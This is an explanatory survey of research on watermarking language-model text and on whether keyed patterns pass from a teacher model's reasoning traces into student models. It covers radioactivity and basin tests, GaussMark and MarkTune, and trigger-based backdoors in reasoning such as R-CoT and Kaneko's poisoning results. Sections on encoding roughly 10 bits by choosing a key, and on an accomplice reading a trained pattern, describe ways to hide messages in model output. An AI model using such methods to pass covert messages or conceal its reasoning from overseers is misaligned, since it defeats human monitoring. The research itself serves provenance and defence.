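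In the experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a favoured-vocabulary watermark and a two-token window. The older Llama-7B stood in for Bob's model. When 5 percent of its training data was watermarked, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, and the model's average benchmark score was 15.9, against 15.8 with no watermarked data. Alice gets stronger evidence if she knows what Bob trained on. If one in a thousand of the texts in her records had gone into his training data, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶, and if one in ten had, it was below 10⁻³⁰.

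If Alice can only prompt Bob's model and read its answers, she has to score new texts that the model writes, counting only the windows that are common in her own marked text. Later experiments with reasoning traces showed how much weaker this text-only test is.

### A test on reasoning traces

In May 2026, Sander and colleagues tested whether their watermark TextSeal would pass from a teacher model's reasoning to that of a student model trained on it. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, and the student was the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher generated reasoning traces for 5,000 mathematics problems, watermarked using a three-token window. They kept only complete traces with correct answers and no long repetitions, and dropped problems that the student could already solve. This left 2,352 TextSeal traces for training. As a control, they trained another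 student on 2,400 unmarked traces from the same teacher.

They looked for the mark by feeding the student each of its training traces and scoring its most likely token at each position, as Alice does when she can run Bob's model. Unlike Alice's usual test, this one used exactly the texts the student had trained on. The p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with more weight on high-entropy positions and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without the weighting.

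The mark did not make the traces less useful for teaching. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 64.5 percent before training and 79.9 percent afterwards, while the control scored 75.5 percent. The student's lead over the control is probably noise. When Sander and colleagues gave every student the same number of traces, the student trained on traces from plain Gumbel-max sampling scored 77.7 percent and the control scored 78.8 percent.

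The tiny p-value rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how much of the pattern would appear in new reasoning. When a student sees training traces it has partly memorised, it will predict the tokens that the teacher chose using the key. The key-holder in the thought experiment has a harder task, because the model is working on new problems and the key-holder can see only what it writes.

### A direction in the weights

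Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, built a test for that harder task. They first studied how training on watermarked traces changes a model's weights. They fine-tuned the same model twice, once on watermarked traces and once on unwatermarked ones, keeping the teacher, questions and training recipe the same.

Fine-tuning adds some number to each weight, and the list of all these changes is called an update. Let Δ_total be the update from the marked traces and Δ_task the update from the unmarked ones. Both students learned the same mathematics, so much of the two updates should agree. To isolate the rest, Chang and colleagues subtract the part of Δ_total that points in the direction of Δ_task:

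Δ_wm = Δ_total − (⟨Δ_total, Δ_task⟩ / ‖Δ_task‖²) Δ_task.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning on unmarked traces changed them by Δ_task = (4, 0), while fine-tuning on marked traces changed them by Δ_total = (5, 1). The inner product ⟨Δ_total, Δ_task⟩ is 5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 20, and the squared length of Δ_task is 16. The formula subtracts 20/16 of Δ_task, which is (5, 0), from Δ_total and leaves (0, 1). The task direction lies along the first weight and the watermark direction along the second.

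Chang and colleagues describe the remainder as the part that only the watermark can explain. That is a little too strong, since some of the remainder will come from chance differences in wording between the two sets of traces. They also moved the marked student's weights in steps along the watermark and task directions, running the 2024 radioactivity test at every point. A short step along the watermark direction destroyed the signal, but it survived much longer steps along the task direction. They call the region where the signal survives a basin, and they mapped it for only one student with one key.

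### Ranking the real key against decoys

Someone who sees only a model's texts can't compute its update. Chang and colleagues instead calculate how those texts would change another model, a small one of their own that they call the probe. For an answer y to a question x, they compute the gradient

g(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the probe assigns to the answer. The gradient gives, for each adjustable weight of the probe, how strongly a small increase would raise the logarithm of that probability. It is the direction in which the probe would start to move if they trained it on the answer, though they never actually do so.

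If a suspect model has inherited a key's pattern, the probe's gradients on the suspect's texts should point in a similar direction to its gradients on the teacher's texts under that key. To check this, Chang and colleagues had the teacher answer 512 questions under the real key and again under each of 999 decoys, random keys that they never used to train a student. They averaged the probe's gradients over the answers for each key, then did the same for the suspect's answers to 1,900 other questions.

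These average gradients all look alike at first because the texts are all step-by-step mathematics. Chang and colleagues therefore collected texts from 43 unrelated models, found the 100 main directions in which their gradients varied, and removed those directions from every average. They then scored each key by the cosine of the angle between what remained of its gradient and of the suspect's. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

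The scores have no fixed scale, so the test uses only their order. With M decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1).

If the real key beats all 999 decoys, p is 1/1000. If nine decoys match or beat it, p is 10/1000, or 1 percent. The real key and the decoys came from the same random process, so if the suspect has nothing to do with the real key, that key is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking and comes first one time in a thousand. With M decoys, p can't fall below 1/(M + 1) no matter how many texts are used. Stronger evidence therefore requires more decoys, each of which takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor.

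This guarantee holds on average over keys, but a company may use one key for years. Chang and colleagues measured how often each key gave false positives on unrelated models when the nominal false-positive rate was 5 percent. The median key's rate was 4.3 percent, and the worst key's was about 25 percent. Before accusing anyone, a key-holder should test the key on many unrelated models.

### Results for 1,200 students

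Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, 50 of each of 24 architectures, and repeated this for windows of one, two and three tokens. The students had between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. Each learned from 1,900 mathematical reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written with TextSeal. The table shows how many students each test detected from their texts alone, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

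| Window | Basin test | Text-only radioactivity test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

These students were solving new problems with an ordinary sampler, and the key-holder saw only their answers, so the result is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can put a keyed pattern into a model's reasoning. Detecting the pattern takes much more text than a single trace provides, though. The test used the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens per student. With a window of one or two tokens and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about 600,000 tokens were enough to detect every student in a separate group of 100.

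The text-only radioactivity test can do better than the table shows. Chang and colleagues ran it without giving extra weight to high-entropy positions. In a smaller comparison, that weighting raised the detection rate from 28 to 60 percent with a one-token window. With a three-token window, the test detected 2 percent of students with or without the weighting at this false-positive rate.

The basin test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics. Chang and colleagues conclude that a copier can escape detection only by giving up the ability that made the traces worth copying, but some architectures fit this less well. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87 percent on GSM8K, yet with a three-token window the test detected only 24 percent of its students, compared with 92 percent for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Gemma-2-2B scored only about 11 percent on GSM8K but had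 clearly picked up the one-token mark, which the radioactivity test found in 88 percent of its students and the basin test in only 7 percent. A low score on one test is therefore poor evidence that a student has no mark.

Detection also depends on how much of the training data is marked and how many weights the trainer adjusts. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the basin test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training traces were marked, but it detected more than 90 percent of students once three quarters were. The 2024 study had found signs of the mark with only 5 percent of the data marked, but there Alice could run the student on texts of her choice and see its exact predictions. The students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional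 ones. As Chang and colleagues enlarged that set, detection rose from 16 to 100 percent.

### Outside mathematics

The trained pattern was much harder to detect when the students answered questions unlike those they had trained on. Chang and colleagues took 100 students trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on five kinds of question, rebuilding the test for each. With a one-token window and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the basin test detected all of the students on new problems from the same collection and 74 percent on another set of competition problems. It detected only 14 percent on GSM8K, 5 percent on code and 1 percent on chat, which is close to chance.

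The plain radioactivity test again gave slightly different results, identifying 19 percent of the students from their code, well above chance, but only 4 percent from their chat. Some one-token habits probably carry over from mathematical prose to programming. With a three-token window, neither test identified more than 4 percent of the students in either subject. A trainer who wants the mark in all of a model's reasoning would probably need marked examples from every subject, and the key-holder has to know which subject to examine.

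### What later training leaves behind

Many models are trained further or compressed before use. Compression that kept the students usable barely affected the basin test. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, logic puzzles or instruction-following also left the mark readable, and the test still detected every student at a 5 percent false-positive rate. But these runs covered only 10 to 20 students each and changed the weights less than a tenth as much as further supervised training did. A longer or stronger run might have a different effect.

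Further supervised training on unmarked text damaged the mark much more. After a round of training on ordinary reasoning about code and science, the basin test did no better than chance. Rewriting the teacher's traces extensively before training also brought the test close to chance, while light rewriting mostly left the mark readable.

Chang and colleagues argue that later supervised training hides the mark from readers of the text without removing it from the weights. As evidence, they report that the version of the radioactivity test that uses the student's predictions still detected nearly all of these students when run on their original training traces. In the appendix, they are more cautious and attribute this success to memorised traces. On new prompts, the same test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The weights clearly retain the marked text, but it's less clear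 that they retain a general habit that the key could reveal. A key-holder who has only new reasoning can't read the mark in either case, so the distinction hardly matters for the thought experiment.

### Hiding an association instead

A trainer can also teach the student a secret association instead of changing word frequencies. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite a tenth of a teacher's reasoning traces to link a trigger to a target. A student trained on these traces should produce the target when given the trigger. The trigger and target can be almost anything, and the teacher's owner keeps them secret.

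Ma and colleagues state four conditions for such a mark. Let T be the original teacher and T′ the teacher with rewritten traces. Student S trains on traces from T, and student S′ trains on traces from T′. V is a check that returns 1 if it finds the mark, Acc is accuracy, and ε is a small number.

- Pr[V(S′) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε: the check nearly always finds the mark in a student that trained on the rewritten traces.
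- Pr[V(S) = 1] ≤ ε: it almost never finds the mark in a student that trained on the originals.
- Acc(S) − Acc(S′) ≤ ε: the rewriting costs the student almost no accuracy.
- Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε: it costs the teacher almost none either.

They tested the method on GSM8K with three students. With 20 prompts, the check found the mark in 99 to 100 percent of attempts, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 2 percent. With only five, it still worked for two students, but it succeeded just 55 percent of the time for the third, Llama-3.2-3B, which fails the first condition. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.0 percent, perhaps because the much larger rewriting model corrected some mistakes. A favoured-vocabulary watermark was undetectable in both Llama students after 20 prompts. That fits the other experiments, in which the key-holder needed far more text to find a statistical mark.

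The association also survived filtering, paraphrasing and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks, all of which made the students worse at mathematics. But the people doing the filtering did not know what to look for. The four conditions don't require the mark to be undetectable to someone reading the traces. Ma and colleagues separately require the rewritten traces to keep their answers and meaning, so that they pass ordinary quality checks, but this is much weaker than cryptographic secrecy. The association is written in the training text, and nothing like a pseudorandom function protects it.

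It also solves a different problem. The student's reasoning on ordinary questions carries no mark, so an accomplice with only a reasoning trace would learn nothing from it. Someone has to type the trigger into the model, as with the meeting place in the *llm cryptography* blog post.

### How many bits get through

In nearly all of these experiments, the key-holder learns one bit, which is whether the student trained on text marked with the key. The basin test suggests a way to send slightly more. With a one-token window, the real key ranked first among 1,000 for 79 percent of students. A trainer could therefore number 1,000 keys in advance, mark the training data with one of them, and have an accomplice identify it. Choosing one of 1,000 keys conveys log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Chang and colleagues didn't try this, and the message would take hundreds of thousands of tokens to read. It would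 also be the same in every trace, because the trainer fixes it before the model sees any user's question. To pass on a door code from a prompt, the model would have to learn how to encode any code it might be given. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* attempts something like this, but none of the watermark experiments do.

Image classifiers can pass on much longer messages. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, put a 64-bit payload into a classifier with a method called TwinMark. They hid one copy in the scores the classifier gives to each possible label and another in its features, the list of numbers with which it represents the image internally. Students that imitated the features reproduced the payload with about 2 bits wrong, and students that imitated the scores got about 7 wrong. Each student inherited only the copy in the output it imitated.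 Karim and colleagues also used the measured difference between teacher and student to prove that 50 to 60 of the bits in the features had to be correct. The mark lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

They also tried payloads of up to 1,024 bits and could still detect the mark in every student, but reading the payload was much harder. At 1,024 bits, 39 percent of the bits they read from the features were wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the errors were independent, the 1,024-bit payload would carry only about 34 bits of information, while the 64-bit payload, with a 3.4 percent error rate, would carry about 50.

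TwinMark shows that distillation can carry a long keyed message when the student model copies rich numerical outputs, but it gives little reason to expect the same from written reasoning. TwinMark's student models are trained on a whole list of precise numbers for every image, and the person who reads the payload also sees such a list. A language model trained on reasoning traces has far less to imitate, because it gets only one token at each position, and that token shows only which candidate was chosen.

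### Watermarks already in use

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026 have a text watermark from launch, and the company has since added it to many older models. It covers all text that these models generate, in every product and worldwide. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. For now, only certain organisations can use the detector, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

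Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Like Gumbel-max sampling, it changes only the source of the randomness. The watermark shows only how likely it is that Claude helped write the text, and contains nothing about the user or the conversation. It is sparse in low-entropy text such as code and factual passages. The sampler adds the watermark, so its presence is not evidence that Anthropic has trained a keyed pattern into Claude's weights or that Claude's text carries a hidden message.

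Anthropic does not specify whether the watermark covers Claude's reasoning. Taken literally, the phrase "all generated text" would include it. But users normally see only a summary of the reasoning, so there is no obvious need to mark the full version if the purpose is to label published text.

If the raw reasoning carries the mark, a model trained on leaked traces could inherit it. Chang and colleagues also tested SynthID with their basin test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, they detected all the students with a one-token window and 78 percent with a three-token window. Anthropic could then use its key to look for copies of Claude, but marked traces would need to have made up a large share of the copy's training data, and Anthropic would need a lot of the copy's writing on the same subject.

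## Can reinforcement learning put a keyed pattern into a model's weights?

In distillation, a student model learns about the key only from the tokens its teacher chose, so it has to see the same window of tokens many times before it can learn which tokens the key favours there. In reinforcement learning, the trainer uses the key more directly, in the program that scores the model's own texts. The trainer needs no marked examples, but the model gets only one score for each text.

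### A trained detector as the secret

An early version of this idea used a detector in place of the usual key, so only someone with the detector could check a text. Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, alternately trained two models. The first generated text, and the second, the detector, learned to distinguish that text from other text. The detector's score was the first model's reward, so the first model learned to generate text that the detector could easily recognise.

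With Llama 2 7B and 128-token continuations of news articles, the detector flagged only 0.1 percent of human texts at a threshold that caught 99 percent of the model's. But much of this accuracy did not depend on a mark. When Xu and colleagues trained only the detector and left the language model unchanged, the detector still flagged just 1.3 percent of human texts at the same threshold, because it could already distinguish this model's writing from a person's. A key-holder has to distinguish marked text from ordinary machine text, which is harder. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) later left the method out of its comparison because the method had failed to produce a usable mark under ordinary sampling.

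### Adding the key to the weights

A learned detector also offers no guarantee about false alarms on unfamiliar text. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) replaces the detector with a formula. Its key ξ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each number is added to a different weight in a single layer, though not every weight in the layer has to be changed. The model then writes with an ordinary sampler. This method involves no training, and anyone who has the original weights can recover the key by subtracting them from the changed ones, but later work turned its test into a reward.

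The test uses the same kind of gradient as the basin test, g(y) = ∇ log p(y), but only for the chosen weights. Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to text y. When the key is small, adding it changes log p(y) by about ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩. The marked model is therefore more likely to write texts whose gradients point in the same direction as the key. To check a text, the key-holder measures this alignment:

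ψ(y) = ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ / (σ‖g(y)‖).

Suppose the key covers only two weights, with σ = 0.1 and ξ = (0.2, 0.1). A text has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. The inner product of ξ and the gradient is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0. Dividing by 0.1 × 5 gives ψ = 2.0.

If the writer of a text had no connection to the key, the text's gradient g is a fixed list of numbers that multiply independent normal random numbers. Their sum is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²‖g‖², so dividing it by σ‖g‖ gives a standard normal variable, regardless of who wrote the text or how predictable it is. That variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5 percent, so a key-holder who flags every text above this threshold has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The text in the example would count as marked at this threshold, but as unmarked at 2.326, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

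This guarantee, like the one for the decoy keys in the basin test, holds only on average over keys. Mathematical texts have similar gradients, so a key that happened to align with what those gradients share would repeatedly give false alarms on unmarked mathematics.

Block and colleagues tested GaussMark on three open models and found almost no loss of ability. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.0 to 61.1 percent and Phi-3.5-mini rose from 84.2 to 85.5, changes small enough to be due to chance. The mark was hardest to detect in Phi-3.5-mini, which writes text with lower entropy than the other two. Block and colleagues don't guarantee that an observer can't tell marked text from ordinary text.

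### How much the key changes the text

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how far GaussMark moves a model from the original. If p is the original model's distribution over texts, p_ξ is the marked model's, and d is the number of weights that receive noise, then on average over keys

D(p_ξ ‖ p) ≤ Cσ²d.

D is the relative entropy from Cachin's definition of secrecy, with the marked and unmarked distributions swapped. The constant C depends on how sharply the model's output responds to changes in those weights. With no noise, the relative entropy is at its minimum of zero, so its slope there is zero. For small changes to the weights, it therefore grows with the square of the size of the change. The average squared length of the key is σ²d.

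Doubling σ quadruples this limit. A smaller σ keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the mark, because detection also depends on σ and d. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get a better trade-off.

### Turning the test into a reward

MarkTune starts by adding a weaker key than GaussMark would need on its own. For Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, the noise added to one weight matrix was about 60 percent as large as the matrix's weights, whereas GaussMark used noise as large as the weights. Zhao and colleagues then trained the model with ψ as the reward. They used a saved copy of the original model to compute ψ, both during training and when checking texts later.

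Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same prompt. The model wrote eight continuations of each prompt, and each received an advantage

A = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

If four continuations score 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is about 0.94, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last continuation more likely and the first two less likely, but limits how much any one update can change the probabilities.

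If ψ were the only objective, the model would sacrifice the quality of its text to raise it. The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a watermark, this penalty works against the reward, since a mark in the weights exists only where the model's probabilities differ from the original's. Zhao and colleagues instead penalised the model for predicting human-written web text badly. The model tries to maximise

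average ψ − λ × cross-entropy,

where cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts each next token of the human text, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model can now move away from the original as long as it remains good at predicting human writing. Penalising distance from a larger model of the same family also worked, though less well.

The table shows the results of this choice with Qwen3-4B. Detection is the share of 200-token news continuations that the test flagged at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

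| Model | Detection | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 4.92 |
| GaussMark alone | 79% | 5.16 |
| Reward, penalty for leaving the original, similar quality to GaussMark | 80% | 5.09 |
| Reward, penalty for leaving the original, stronger mark | 94% | 5.46 |
| Reward, penalty for predicting human text badly | 96% | 5.04 |
| Reward, no penalty | 99% | 5.88 |

Zhao and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of training. If a language model already predicts human text well, a small change to it in the right direction raises the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the cross-entropy only in proportion to the square of that size. Halving the change therefore halves the gain in score and reduces the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter.

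A trainer who copied MarkTune's design would give up some secrecy, because Zhao and colleagues dropped the penalty that would keep the marked model hard to distinguish from the original. The marked model's text stays fluent, but an observer who can compare the two models has more differences to find.

### Results on ordinary text

Zhao and colleagues trained on web pages and tested on news articles and on long answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. The models used an ordinary sampler to generate 200 tokens for each of 500 prompts, and the detector ran without the prompts. The table shows detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

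| Watermark | Qwen3-4B, news | Qwen3-4B, answers | Llama 2 7B, news | Llama 2 7B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured vocabulary, distilled into the weights | 76% | 54% | 58% | 75% |
| GaussMark | 79% | 73% | 71% | 62% |
| MarkTune | 96% | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Gumbel-max, applied by the sampler | 98% | 94% | 99% | 99% |

A mark in the weights can be nearly as readable as one the sampler adds. The mark also carried over from web pages to two other kinds of writing, though neither was wholly new to the model, because web pages are so varied. For Qwen3-4B's news texts, detection rose with length, from 41 percent at 50 tokens to 74 percent at 100 and 99 percent at 400.

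Part of MarkTune's pattern is already in the weights before training begins, because the trainer has added the key to them. To measure the effect of the reward alone, Zhao and colleagues also trained the original Qwen3-4B with the key only in the scoring program. Detection reached 95 percent, but the model scored well by writing worse text, with perplexity rising to 6.21 and the share of repeated three-token sequences rising from 4 to 16 percent. With a penalty ten times as strong, the text was about as good as MarkTune's and detection was 81 percent. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a keyed pattern from scores alone.

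When the reward was the score of a favoured-vocabulary watermark instead of ψ, detection was 91 percent at a perplexity of 5.09. That watermark had a one-token window, which is the easiest kind to learn through distillation, and the paper did not report a version with a longer window.

The pattern is also specific to its key. When Zhao and colleagues tested the marked model's texts with ten other keys, between 0.8 and 1.4 percent were flagged as marked, close to the expected 1 percent. This specificity would make it much easier to send a 10-bit message by choosing one of 1,000 keys. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, MarkTune still detected 80 percent of 200-token texts, while the 999 wrong keys would together produce a false alarm for about one text in ten. An accomplice could therefore usually identify the key from a single text, though the message would still be the same in every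 text.

After light paraphrasing, 85 percent of Qwen3-4B's marked texts were still detectable, and the same was true after translation into French and back. After heavy paraphrasing, only 25 percent were. After 1,500 steps of further fine-tuning on web text with LoRA, detection in new texts fell from 96 to 73 percent. For the model trained with the key only in the scoring program, detection fell faster, to 50 percent, or 38 percent with the stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues did not test further fine-tuning of all the weights, which could weaken the mark more.

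### Rewards on reasoning traces

These detection rates all come from ordinary generated text. During training, the models wrote at most 256 tokens at a time, whereas reasoning traces can run to thousands. The experiments used GSM8K only to check that the marked models could still do mathematics. There appears to be no published experiment that rewards a model for a keyed statistical pattern in its chain of thought.

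Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoT*, came closest. They used GRPO to reward correct answers, and also to reward extra checking steps in the reasoning when the prompt contained a secret trigger word. On two sets of mathematics problems, the extra steps appeared in at least 99.8 percent of responses to prompts with the trigger and in none without it. After further supervised fine-tuning, the rate with the trigger stayed above 95 percent. The trigger word always came with a special system prompt, so these results don't show how much effect the word has by itself. The secret word also makes the extra steps appear but can't be used to decode text. Anyone can see the steps when they appear, and reasoning produced without the trigger carries no mark.

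In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) put an ownership mark in a model by aligning its internal representations of important reasoning tokens with a secret set of directions. They report that the model still reasons well and that the mark survives fine-tuning. The method in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) instead uses the reasoning to guide a watermark that appears only in the final answer.

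GaussMark's statistic ψ would still be standard normal over the choice of key for any fixed reasoning trace that has no connection to the key, however long or predictable the trace is. But this result averages over keys, so a key-holder who used one key on many mathematical traces would first need to check how often it gave false alarms on unmarked ones. The ten other keys had low false-alarm rates on news texts, which probably resemble each other less than solutions to algebra problems do.

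Reasoning has low entropy, which would weaken the mark, but ψ handles predictable tokens better than the plain Gumbel-max score does. When the original model is almost certain of a token, the gradient of that token's log-probability is close to zero, so the token adds almost no signal and almost no noise. The mark should be about as easy to detect in a trace with 900 certain tokens and 100 uncertain ones as in the 100 uncertain ones alone. A long trace could contain enough uncertain tokens to reveal the mark, if the model learns to keep up the pattern for thousands of tokens.

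Reinforcement learning might also help with the shortage of training data. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to distil a watermark into a version of Llama 2 7B specialised in mathematics. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell almost to zero, and the watermark was barely detectable. They blamed flawed working in the watermarked solutions and a training set with only about 2 percent of the examples they thought necessary. In reinforcement learning, the model writes as many solutions as the compute budget allows, and a reward for correct answers discourages bad solutions.

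The reward for correctness would compete with the reward for the keyed pattern on some problems but not on others. Suppose a trace earns 1 point for a correct answer plus a small multiple of ψ. If four of the eight attempts at a problem are correct, correctness mostly decides which ones become more likely. If all eight are correct, the point for correctness cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and only the differences in ψ remain. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies those differences, however small. The model could therefore learn the pattern mainly from problems it always solves or never solves. *SWaRL* (2026) describes a similar reward for program code, which combines a learned watermark detector with whether the code passes its tests.

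A correct answer doesn't guarantee normal-looking reasoning, though. The mark gets stronger with every token the model is uncertain about, so the model could raise its score by padding a finished, correct solution with loose prose. A reader without the key would notice the padding. The trainer would need another penalty to prevent this, and human web text is a poor guide to what a reasoning trace should look like.

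## Can a pattern be learned in training and still stay secret?

The strongest proofs that text can hide a message depend on a pseudorandom function. A student model trained on keyed text doesn't have the key, so its teacher's choices should be indistinguishable from random ones. Yet students have learned watermarks, including some strong ones. Cryptographically, this is possible only if those watermarks were not perfectly hidden or if the students learned from something besides the text.

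### Why a student should learn nothing

*Pseudorandom Functions*, a tutorial by Bogdanov and Rosen, opens with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had a small program on a Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to study its outputs and then predict the output for an untried number.

The outputs of a pseudorandom function contain enough information to win this challenge. Each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after a few hundred bits only one 128-bit key is likely to fit, but finding that key is difficult.

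Bogdanov and Rosen show that predicting new outputs of F_k is as hard as distinguishing F_k from a truly random function. Suppose a program could study some inputs and outputs of F_k and then predict a one-bit output for a new input better than chance. We could test an unknown function, either F_k or a truly random one, by giving the program examples from it and checking the program's prediction. The prediction would be right more than half the time for F_k, but only half the time for a random function, whose output on a new input is unrelated to the examples. The program would therefore distinguish the two, which no feasible program can do if F_k is pseudorandom.

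Their proof concerns functions. Extending it to text is an inference, but a short one. Both the software that writes a Gumbel-max watermark and the software that detects it use the key only to compute F_k, and both would run just as well on numbers from a truly random function. Anyone with access to an unknown source could therefore run this test:

1. Generate training text with a teacher whose sampler takes its numbers from the source.
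2. Fine-tune a student on that text.
3. Have the student write new text with an ordinary sampler. Keep only the tokens that follow windows absent from the training text, and count each window once.
4. Get the source's numbers for those tokens and compute the average detection score.

If the source is random, the training text is unrelated to the source's numbers for new windows, so the average score is 1 per token, apart from chance variation, exactly as in unmarked text. If the source is F_k and the student has learned to continue the pattern in new windows, the average is higher. The whole test takes little more computation than an ordinary training run, so a student that could do this would break the pseudorandom function. As long as F_k is secure, no student of any size can continue the pattern in windows it has never seen.

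Reinforcement learning has the same problem. By definition, a tester of a pseudorandom function may choose each input after seeing earlier outputs, so the tester can be a program that uses F_k to score a model's own attempts.

Some watermarks also have no repeated pattern for a model to memorise. In the scheme by Christ and colleagues, each response has its own label, so the same keyed numbers practically never come up twice. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes another scheme that uses a fresh pseudorandom seed for each response, so an observer finds no correlations between responses, no matter how many they collect. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that undetectability implies that nobody can learn the detection key from the text. A student model could reproduce such a mark by reciting a long training passage word for word, but it could not put the mark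 into its own reasoning.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) presents a watermark that stays secret because its pattern can't feasibly be learned. The proof that the watermark is undetectable assumes that no feasible algorithm can learn a certain class of functions from examples when a third of the labels are wrong.

### Rules that training cannot install

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a closely related result for backdoors. An attacker adds labelled examples to a model's training data so that the model gives a chosen response whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. If the training works, the model gives that response only to those inputs, so it is itself a program that recognises them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good program. A defender with enough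 labelled examples can therefore feasibly learn any rule that training can install.

To test this, Kaneko used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. A list x was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where "mod 1024" means the remainder after division by 1,024 and the weights w are the attacker's secret. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule only asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. A small change to any number can then move the remainder anywhere, and inputs that look alike give no hint about one another.

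Kaneko fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on data that included 10,000 triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same original model on an equal number of labelled examples. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
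| Sixteen random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

With random weights, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples without finding the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so a specialised algorithm might have found the rule even though fine-tuning didn't. But the trainer in the thought experiment uses fine-tuning.

Kaneko got similar results with triggers made of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. As the rule became more complex, the number of examples the attacker and defender each needed grew at nearly the same rate. The results were also similar for three published backdoor attacks designed to evade particular detectors, with average accuracy between 79 and 90 percent for the attacker and between 80 and 88 percent for the defender.

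The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples like the attacker's. For keyed reasoning, those examples would be the teacher's marked traces, which a trainer would keep private. An observer would have to work from the student's text, where the pattern is usually weaker. This lack of good examples makes the observer's task harder, but it is not a cryptographic barrier.

### Keyed choices as entries in a table

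Most watermarks that student models have learned reuse the key's choices. With a one-token window, the key favours the same tokens every time "so" comes before them. A student can learn this by memorising which tokens tend to follow each window, without having to predict the pseudorandom function.

The size of the table depends on the length of the window. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible windows of one token, 50,000² of two and 50,000³ of three. Chang and colleagues trained each student on 1,900 traces. If each trace had 4,000 tokens, that would be 7.6 million tokens per student.

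| Window | Possible windows | How much of the table 7.6 million tokens could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | Every row, about 150 times over |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | At most 0.3% of rows, once each |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | At most 0.000006% of rows, once each |

A student can learn something useful about a three-token watermark from 1,900 traces only because some windows are much more likely than others. A few, such as "we need to", are very common in mathematical reasoning, while most of the 125 trillion possible windows never occur in any text. The student can learn the rows for the common windows, and those windows come up again when it writes.

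In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-7B on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked teacher and measured how closely the student followed the key after different windows. The student followed the key more closely after windows that had occurred more often in the training data, and it learned almost nothing from windows that made up less than 0.005 percent of the data. At most 20,000 different windows can each make up 0.005 percent of a text, however long the windows are, so the useful part of the table is always small. With longer windows, that part also covers less of what the student writes.

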